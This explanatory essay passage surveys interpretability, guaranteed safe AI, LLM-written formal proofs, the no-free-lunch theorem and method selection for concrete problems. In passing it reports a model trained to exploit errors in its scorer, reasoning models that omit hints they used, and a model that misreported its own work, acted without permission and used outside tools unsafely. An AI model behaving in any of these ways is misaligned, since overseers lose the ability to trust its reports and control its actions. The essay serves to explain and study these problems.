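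The first unit alone can't distinguish a parcel from a letter, but combinations of the two units can. If the units' values are (−0.5, 0.87), multiplying them by each concept's values and adding the products gives −0.5 for "invoice", 1 for "parcel" and −0.5 for "letter". In a real network, researchers have to find these combinations, called features, without knowing the concepts in advance.

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed study of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial LLM. They worked as follows:

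1. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of each layer that process a token after attention has gathered information for it. It used 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word, and kept the strongest connections.
3. They looked at texts that activated each feature and gave it a label, such as "Texas".
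4. They changed features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as their diagram predicted.

The model went through an intermediate step, without writing it down, when it had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activated features for Texas before answering Austin, and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered Sacramento.

Its method of addition was less familiar. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Wang's concern about self-explanation applied to this model, because it described how people add rather than how it had added.

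The researchers gained a satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The second network only approximates the first, and the diagrams don't show why attention focuses on particular tokens. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. At two hours each, a million prompts would take 1,000 person-years, although language models can now do some of this work.

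Reading a reasoning model's written steps takes much less work, but the steps may leave out something that affected the answer. In another study from 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

A partial understanding of a model can still reveal a serious fault. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by using interpretability, while the team that could only send it prompts failed. Unlike people checking an ordinary model, the teams knew there was a fault to find.

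### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to obtain guarantees about a system whose internal workings nobody can interpret. They think testing alone is inadequate for powerful systems. Testers had examined ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Better engineering theory, by contrast, helped to make bridges much safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

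Their proposal has three parts. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose a neural network chooses the speed of a delivery robot, and the specification is that the robot must never hit anyone while it is moving. In the world model, the robot starts braking within half a second, slows by 2 metres per second every second, and shares the floor with people who may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.

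At a speed of v metres per second, the robot needs 0.5 + v/2 seconds to stop and covers 0.5v + v²/4 metres. A person walking towards it covers up to 1 + v metres in that time. The robot can therefore stop safely if the nearest person is more than

1 + 1.5v + v²/4

metres away. At 2 metres per second, this distance is 5 metres. If someone is 4 metres away and the network proposes that speed, a small program can reject the proposal and make the robot brake. Nobody has to know why the network proposed it. People do have to understand the formula and the assumptions behind it.

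For aircraft controllers, engineers can write such a world model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that LLMs could write models of more complicated systems as programs for experts to inspect, but they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. The verifier can instead account for a range of things a person might do, just as the robot's world model allows people to walk in any direction.

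The world model can't include everything that might matter, though. For example, someone may run at 4 metres per second, or spilled oil may double the braking distance. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound can be small. If ε is one in 1,000, the bound is only 37% after 1,000 steps, which a robot making two decisions a second takes in about eight minutes. Raising the bound to 99% for the same number of steps requires ε to be about one in 100,000.

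Their second reply is that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan reliably, so if such an AI can exist, sufficiently accurate world models can exist too. This is less convincing, because the AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every way of causing harm. The AI's predictions might also be inside a network that nobody can inspect.

They also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which is an advantage over testing alone. If the robot's world model assumes a walking speed of 2 metres per second, an engineer can read this and object that children run. A record of a thousand safe journeys may not show that no child was present.

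### Proofs about software

This idea is easiest to apply to software, because the world model only has to describe a computer, and programmers can define some requirements exactly. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most programs. The best-known program with one is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for its 8,700 lines of code ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. That is more than four and a half hours per line of code.

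Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

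Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. At a million tests a second, trying every ten-byte input would take about 38 billion years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote proofs that the compiled programs meet them. The proofs, written for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, cover every input up to 64 megabytes. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof.

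Trying to prove a program correct can also reveal its errors. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. In libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory reserved for its data, an error called a buffer overflow that attackers can often exploit. Asking a model to review the code may not be enough, since category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes errors in blockchain software that formal verification caught and Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

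The checker verifies all 180 million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them, which would take about 250 person-years at ten seconds a line. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that the checker is small and itself verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it. In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the same arrangement let Claude write 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for a proof of the theorem.

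The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress, though, because most of the new proofs cover much less. The seL4 team proved that the system's code does what a detailed specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the libraries show that 239 test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could pass and still produce the wrong output, such as an upside-down picture. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard, which is closer to what the seL4 team did.

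The proofs also assume a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design with relatively simple instructions. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. The project behind it combines leading AI models with expert guidance. Like Claude's proofs, this one covers the compiled machine code, so it holds even if there is an error in the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code.

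In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a software library, and got 16 sets of corrections. The errors were real, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that finding them doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) warns that people mean different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs.

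These proofs weaken Wang's objection where a program can check the result. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, notes that people understand less of a program when an AI agent wrote it, so they need another way to know that it is correct. A proof can show this whether the agent is a neural network or a logic-based system. A buyer who needs software that never crashes can therefore have the more capable network write it and use the checker to confirm that it won't crash.

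### Tasks without a checkable specification

No such check exists for much of what people ask of AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "Go for a walk every day" is good advice for most people but bad for someone with a broken ankle, so the specification would need a detailed model of each user's life. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

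Honesty is just as hard to specify, and the most capable networks do not always behave honestly. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

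A more capable model can behave better than a less capable one. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Behaviour therefore improved with one model and got worse with the next, and OpenAI had to test each model to find out. The tests caught the problem before release, but they can't show that a model which passes will behave well in untested situations.

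On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as a distant goal because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

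Developers can still check parts of such behaviour from outside the network. The harness can block access to an outside service until the user approves, and a program can check the model's claim that it ran the tests against a log of its commands. These checks don't catch a misleading summary in which every statement is true.

Nobody has built a logic-based system as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, so Astra's behaviour is not evidence that such a system would have behaved better. Switching to logic would not remove the difficulty where nobody can specify good behaviour, because someone would still have to write that specification as rules or goals. A cautious buyer can instead give the network less access, have a person approve its important actions, or leave the task to people.

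## How to choose an approach for a concrete problem

An insurer, a weather service and a research funder can reasonably make different choices based on the same evidence about neural networks, because they have different problems to solve. No ranking of methods holds for every problem, and the no-free-lunch theorem formalizes this idea.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a bus was late on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and two people predict whether it will be late on Thursday and Friday. Ana expects the pattern to continue, so she predicts it will be late on both days. Ben predicts it will be on time on both days. The table shows how many of each person's two predictions come true.

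| Thursday and Friday | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Late, late | 2 | 0 |
| Late, on time | 1 | 1 |
| On time, late | 1 | 1 |
| On time, on time | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, Ana, Ben and anyone else do equally well, whatever their method. The theorem generalises this to all possible problems. If each problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen.

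The condition is strong, because it means that the past contains no information about the future. If roadworks are delaying the bus, "late, late" might have a probability of 0.7 and the other outcomes 0.1 each. Ana then gets 1.6 predictions right on average and Ben 0.4. Any method's average score can be calculated the same way, by multiplying its score on each possible problem by the probability of that problem and adding up the results. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, therefore says that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on. Ana's method is good because late buses tend to stay late, and it would be bad in a city where they didn't.

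Real problems rarely meet the theorem's condition. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, discusses an exact version for search problems. If a set of problems includes a weather map on which neighbouring towns have similar temperatures, the theorem requires the set to include every map made by shuffling those temperatures among the towns, and all the maps in the set must be equally likely. Real weather does not meet these requirements. Sets that contain every shuffled version of their members are also very rare. For functions that give a yes or no for each of five inputs, only 63 of about 4.3 billion possible sets qualify.

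As Wolpert points out, knowing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell us which method suits the likely ones. People usually find out by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the data and choosing the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that predicts it worst would work equally well. Anyone who chooses the best predictor is therefore assuming that a method that did well on past cases will tend to do well on new ones. That assumption is reasonable, but it gets weaker as the new cases differ more from the old.

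Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that one method can work on many kinds of problem, because real data mostly contain simple patterns and neural networks are biased towards them. They reject the conclusion some people draw from the theorem, that every problem needs its own special method. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned a good deal, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. GPT-3, and even language models with random weights, assigned higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate.

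Goldblum and colleagues also found that comparing many methods does little harm. If someone tests 1,000 methods on 10,000 held-back cases, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that no method's true error rate is more than 2.2 percentage points above its measured rate. It is therefore sensible to start with a general method and test it against alternatives.

### Rice's algorithm selection problem

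In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice posed the **algorithm selection problem**, which is to find a rule that assigns a good algorithm to each problem in a set, given a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. Kotthoff (2012) explains in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* that most practical versions also use features, which are properties of a problem that one can measure before solving it. A program runs all the algorithms on sample problems and learns to predict from the features which algorithm will do best on a new problem.

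Suppose solver A takes 1 second on half of a company's scheduling problems and 100 seconds on the rest, and solver B is fast exactly where A is slow.

| Policy | Average time |
|---|---|
| Always use the same solver | 50.5 seconds |
| Use a selector that is right 90% of the time | 10.9 seconds |
| Run both on one processor until one finishes | 2 seconds |
| Use a selector that is always right | 1 second |

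Running both solvers wastes half the processor's time, but here it beats a fairly good selector, because a wrong choice adds 99 seconds. Selection is more useful when the candidates need too much computing power to run side by side.

Rice considered finding good features one of the most important parts of the problem, and one of the vaguest. The selector that predicts best is not always the best one to use. Kotthoff reports that some researchers preferred a selector that was easy to understand, and others one that needed little computation.

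### A procedure for choosing

Someone choosing between a neural network, a logic-based system and an ordinary program can look at features of the problem that tend to matter, even though they seldom have hundreds of past projects to learn from. Suppose a hospital wants to reduce missed appointments.

1. State the goal and choose a measure that fits it. If 10% of patients miss their appointments, a program that predicts that everyone will come is 90% accurate and useless. The money saved each month is a better measure.
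2. Find out whether anyone can write down the rules or has examples. Nobody knows exact rules for who will forget an appointment, but the hospital has records of 80,000 past ones, so a system that learns is the natural choice.
3. Ask how much the new cases will differ from the old. Next month's patients at the same clinics will be much like last month's, but those at a new clinic in another town may not be.
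4. Work out what an error costs and whether anyone can check the answers. Suppose a reminder call costs 2 euros, a missed appointment wastes 100, and a call prevents half of the absences. A call then pays for itself if the chance of an absence is above 4%. A needless call does little harm, so staff needn't check each prediction. They would have to if the system cancelled appointments.
5. Count the available data, time and money, including the staff who will maintain the system.
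6. Run a cheap trial against a simple baseline, such as calling everyone who missed their last appointment. If the trained system saves hardly more than this rule does, the hospital should keep the rule.

The trial has to be large enough to show a difference. On 100 cases, a system that is right 90% of the time will usually score between 84% and 96%, so a three-point lead is weak evidence that one system is better.

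The answers suggest where to start, though the trial may show that something else works better.

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Exact rules, few examples | An ordinary program or a solver |
| Many examples, no good rules | A trained network or boosted trees |
| Varied requests in ordinary language | An LLM |
| Exact rules, but far too many possibilities | A network that proposes or judges steps, with search or a checker |
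| Costly errors that nobody can catch in time | A narrower system, or a person |

### Tables of data

The hospital's records form a table with a row for each appointment and columns for details such as the patient's age. For many years, the default choice for such data was **gradient-boosted trees**. A program builds small decision trees one at a time, each to correct the errors that remain. Suppose four parcels travelled 10, 20, 200 and 300 kilometres and took 1, 1, 3 and 5 days. The program starts by predicting the average, 2.5 days, for each parcel. The first tree splits the parcels at 100 kilometres, subtracting 1.5 days from the predictions for the shorter distances and adding 1.5 days to those for the longer ones. The predictions for the first two parcels are now right, and those for the other two are each wrong by a day, which the next tree can correct.

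Pretrained tabular networks are the main new rival. Their developers typically train them once, on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. A user then supplies a table of past cases and a new row with a missing value, and the network predicts that value without changing its weights, much as an LLM picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on 142 real tables. Pretrained networks were clearly best on half of the tables and matched the best rival on another 20%. They lost mainly on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the system has to make predictions about, for example, a hospital that does not appear in its training data. They had also seemed weak at predicting later cases from earlier ones, but this was mostly because those tables tended to be large. The useful feature, in Rice's terms,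 was therefore the number of rows rather than the passage of time.

The strongest rivals were often ordinary neural networks, trained and carefully tuned on each table, rather than trees. Asking only whether to use a neural network would therefore miss most of what matters here.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) introduced a pretrained network that came first overall on the same benchmark. Prior Labs reports that tuned ordinary networks still did better on large tables, grouped data and predictions of later cases, but by a smaller margin than before. The new network accepts up to a million rows, but above 128,000 its running time grows with the square of the number of rows, so a million rows take about 61 times as long as 128,000. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark also work for Prior Labs, which is a reason for caution, although they published results unfavourable to the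 company's earlier models.

Two details can make such a trial misleading, and the first is how the testers divide the data. Purucker and colleagues give the example of an investigator and a bank that have the same records of card payments. The investigator, who is looking for fraud among past payments, can test a system on a random sample of them. The bank wants to stop fraud in new payments, so it has to test on payments made after those in the training data. A random sample would make the system look better than it will be in use.

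A fair trial also gives every candidate the same number of attempts, since many of these systems make several predictions from altered copies of the table and average them. *FTFM* (2026) reports that its own network was not significantly worse than its rival TabFM when each had only one attempt, and concludes that some of the published performance of such models comes from averaging.

With 80,000 records, the hospital should probably try a pretrained network first for its existing clinics. For the new clinic, it should also tune tree-based models and ordinary networks, and test all of them on whole clinics left out of the training data.

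### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have both rules and examples. They know the main physical equations, but even the largest computers can solve them only roughly, and small errors grow from day to day. A network can instead learn from past weather how storms tend to move. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 5,000 recorded storms and on a reconstruction of the world's past weather, which meteorologists had made by combining observations with a physical model. The network therefore still depends partly on the equations.

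*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares an AI model's forecasts with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September 2026, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the Center, by as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

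The model predicted a storm's strength only about as well as the official forecast did. The best results came from a method that combines several models and corrects their usual biases as the season goes on. Predicting a storm's path may therefore require a different system from predicting its strength.

The rival official forecast also uses AI. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the Center began using DeepMind's model in its forecasts in 2025. In October 2026, the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. One storm is weak evidence, and averages over the season are much more informative.

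The steadiness of a forecast can matter as well as its accuracy. An evacuation is expensive to start and hard to reverse, so the Center's forecasters change their predictions gradually, even though this makes their errors slightly larger. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but its early forecasts changed far more from one to the next than the official ones. A shipping company that can change course every few hours might prefer the model's forecast, while a mayor who has to decide once whether to evacuate might prefer the steadier official one.

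Other networks have done much worse. A network from the European weather centre predicted storm paths very well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than simply using historical averages. Comparing the network with this simple baseline was enough to reveal the fault. In August 2026 the centre introduced a simple correction, which cut the strength errors to about a third of their size when the developers applied it to the 2025 storms. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) also warns against treating AI hurricane models as a single group.

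### Chess with and without search

Chess has exact rules, and a program can try out moves without risk. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play if it never looked ahead. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the chess program Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. The network rated every legal move and played the one it rated highest. In fast online games against people, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895.

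The network did less well against other programs. In the researchers' tournament it had a rating of 2299, while Stockfish, which combines a small network with search, had 2706 with only a twentieth of a second per move. (The network has two ratings because ratings from different groups of players are not comparable.) In the standard rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, so with a 407-point difference the network would score about 9 points in 100 games. It also needed Stockfish to produce its training data.

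Stockfish is also weaker without a neural network. When its developers added one in 2020, the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games against the old version as it lost. In 2023 they removed all the hand-written rules that captured expert opinions about good positions, which had become unnecessary. They kept the search, which was still useful because looking ahead takes so little computation when the rules of the game are exact.

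These ratings are from 2024, and chess programs of both kinds have improved since. Search is still the right choice for anyone who wants the strongest possible moves, but a practice partner that plays like a beginner requires another approach, such as a network trained to predict beginners' moves.

### A roster for 30 nurses

A roster also has exact rules, and one mistake can make the whole roster unusable. Suppose a hospital ward needs a roster for 30 nurses over 28 days. Each day, every nurse gets an early, late or night shift or a day off, which makes 840 assignments and about 5 × 10⁵⁰⁵ possible rosters. Each day needs six nurses on the early shift, six on the late shift and four on the night shift. No nurse may work more than 15 shifts in the 28 days, or work an early shift straight after a night shift.

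Suppose the ward asks an LLM to write the roster directly, and each assignment is valid with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The whole roster is then valid with probability 0.999⁸⁴⁰, or about 43%. A short program can check every rule in a fraction of a second, so the ward can keep asking until a roster passes. This takes about 2.3 attempts on average (1/0.43).

| Chance that one assignment is valid | Chance that the whole roster is valid | Average attempts with an exact checker |
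|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02% | About 4,600 |
| 99.9% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 99.99% | 92% | 1.1 |

Even though each assignment is 99.9% reliable, the ward would get an invalid roster more than half the time without a checker. Adding a checker makes the method practical at that reliability, but it would still be unworkable at 99%.

The assumption of independence overstates the LLM's chance of producing a valid roster, though. If the LLM has misinterpreted the rule about nights, it may break that rule in every attempt, and asking again won't help. Passing the checker's error messages back to the LLM so that it can repair the roster would help more.

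A **constraint solver** takes the rules as input and returns only rosters that obey them. If it tries giving a nurse Monday's night shift, it immediately rules out an early shift for her on Tuesday. If that leaves only the six nurses needed for Tuesday's early shift, it assigns all six, which rules out further possibilities. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Many solvers also record the combination of choices that caused the contradiction so that they never try it again.

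Solvers can also prove that no valid roster exists. This ward needs 16 × 28 = 448 shifts, and its 30 nurses can work at most 450. If one nurse is on leave for the whole period, the other 29 can work at most 435. Once a solver has shown that the task is impossible, the manager can arrange temporary staff for at least 13 shifts. If an LLM submitted rosters to a checker instead, every roster would fail, and the LLM could keep trying unless it detected the shortage.

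No solver is fast on every problem, so the ward can set a time limit and accept the best valid roster found by then. It can also use a solver that tries several strategies in parallel, such as Google's CP-SAT. This helps for the same reason that running solvers A and B together worked well.

The LLM is more useful for understanding what the nurses want. A nurse might write, "I can't work Tuesdays because of my son's therapy, and I'd rather avoid Monday nights." The LLM can turn this into a strict rule for Tuesdays and a penalty for Monday nights. The solver then looks for a valid roster with a low total penalty. But a Monday night shift ends on Tuesday morning, so perhaps the strict rule should cover it too.

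Suppose the ward receives 60 requests and the LLM translates each correctly with probability 0.98. The chance that all 60 are right is only about 30%, and the checker can't catch a mistranslated request. The ward should therefore show each nurse the rule in plain words and ask for confirmation, which takes a minute per nurse.

A sensible baseline is the ward's current method, perhaps adjusting last month's roster by hand. The ward could run both methods on the past six months of requests and compare the broken rules, the hours of work and the number of changes nurses would have asked for. A current LLM agent might well propose the same design, write the constraints and call a solver by itself. The ward would still benefit from the solver, because it guarantees that the roster follows the stated rules however the LLM behaves.

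### AGI itself as the problem

The procedure is much harder to apply when choosing a route to AGI. People disagree about the goal, there is no past success that people agree on to learn from, and a full-scale trial can cost billions. Rice's approach cannot be used because it requires learning from many similar problems, and AGI is a single problem.

When choosing an approach, funders and researchers can easily confuse the one most likely to succeed with the one where another researcher would add most. Suppose a walker has gone missing, most likely in a forest where 200 people are already searching. Another volunteer may do more good by checking the river bank, where nobody has looked.

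The numbers in the next table are invented to show the calculation. They are not estimates.

| | Neural networks | Rival route |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers now | 50,000 | 100 |
| Chance of reaching AGI within 20 years | 60% | 1% |
| Chance with 100 more researchers | 60.1% | 1.5% |
| Increase in the chance that at least one route succeeds | 0.10 points | 0.20 points |

The rival's success changes the last row only if neural networks fail, which has a probability of 0.4, so its gain of 0.5 points adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 points. Neural networks' gain of 0.1 points matters only if the rival fails, so it adds 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.10 points. A hundred extra researchers therefore add twice as much on the rival route, even though neural networks are 60 times as likely to succeed.

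A field can be right to put nearly all its effort into one route even when its next recruit should work on another. Suppose each further hundred researchers on the rival route add half as much as the hundred before. The second hundred then add 0.10 points, the same as they would on neural networks, and the third add only 0.05. The best number to move is therefore between 100 and 200, at most 0.4% of those now working on neural networks.

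Modest changes to the numbers reverse the result. If a hundred more researchers raised the rival's chance by 0.2 points instead of 0.5, they would add only 0.08 points overall and would do more good working on neural networks. The calculation also assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. If AGI is much harder than expected, both will probably fail, which makes the rival less useful as a backup. Researchers are also not interchangeable, and someone with ten years of experience in logic may contribute far more there than in training networks.

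### How a new result should shift effort

To continue the invented example, suppose the rival route has a 10% chance of scaling, meaning that it keeps improving as its budget grows. If it scales, 100 more researchers raise its chance of success by 5 percentage points; otherwise, they add nothing. The average gain is therefore 0.5 percentage points, as shown in the table.

Suppose a funder pays to test the rival route at several budgets. A route that scales would pass 80% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass by luck 10% of the time. If the rival has a 10% chance of scaling, the chance that it scales and passes is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the chance that it passes without scaling is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

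| Result of the trial | Chance that the rival scales | What 100 more researchers add there |
|---|---|---|
| No trial yet | 10% | 0.20 points |
| Pass | 0.08/0.17 = 47% | 0.94 points |
| Fail | 0.02/0.83 = 2.4% | 0.05 points |

The trial is worth running because its result could change the decision. If the rival route passes, many more people should join it. If it fails, the next hundred researchers should go to neural networks, where they add about 0.10 points.

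News about neural networks also changes the value of working on a rival approach. If a breakthrough raised neural networks' chance of success from 60% to 90%, the rival would be needed only 10% of the time, and its next hundred researchers would add 0.05 points instead of 0.20. But the breakthrough might also leave less for extra researchers to do on neural networks, so one would have to recalculate the figures for both approaches. Bad news about neural networks makes a rival more valuable only if the rival doesn't have the same weakness.

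### Concentrating effort or spreading it

The best argument for concentrating funding on one approach is that, as Goldblum and colleagues point out, transformers now handle problems that once needed separate, specialised methods. Everyone who uses a shared method benefits from improvements to it and from shared chips and software. The value of some ideas also becomes clear only at a large scale, as the transformer's did, so a funder who divides a budget among ten approaches may learn nothing useful about any of them. Waiting may also make sense, because if neural networks get better at writing and running experiments, testing a rival approach in five years will cost much less than testing it today.

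On the other hand, companies already spend so much on neural networks that a small public budget makes little difference there. According to Scientific American, many researchers consider the dominance of neural networks an unhealthy monopoly. Few researchers took neural networks seriously in 2004, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. We remember that bet because it succeeded, but most small bets on unpopular ideas fail.

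A rival route can also be valuable without reaching AGI. Constraint solvers, proof checkers and chess search all came from symbolic research, and each is now more useful because a neural network can work with it. The invented table leaves out this benefit, so it understates the value of rival routes. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Nature that arguing over which view is right is a distraction: "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better." That attitude suits someone building a robot today, but it depends on other people having developed the methods first.

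A funder can get much of the benefit of both strategies by paying in stages. With 20 million euros, for example, it could give ten groups with different approaches 1 million each for a trial at several budgets, and keep the other 10 million for the groups that pass. If the invented figures applied to each group independently, between one and two would pass on average, and about half of those would pass by luck. There would be about a 16% chance that none passed, in which case the funder could spend the remaining money on neural networks.
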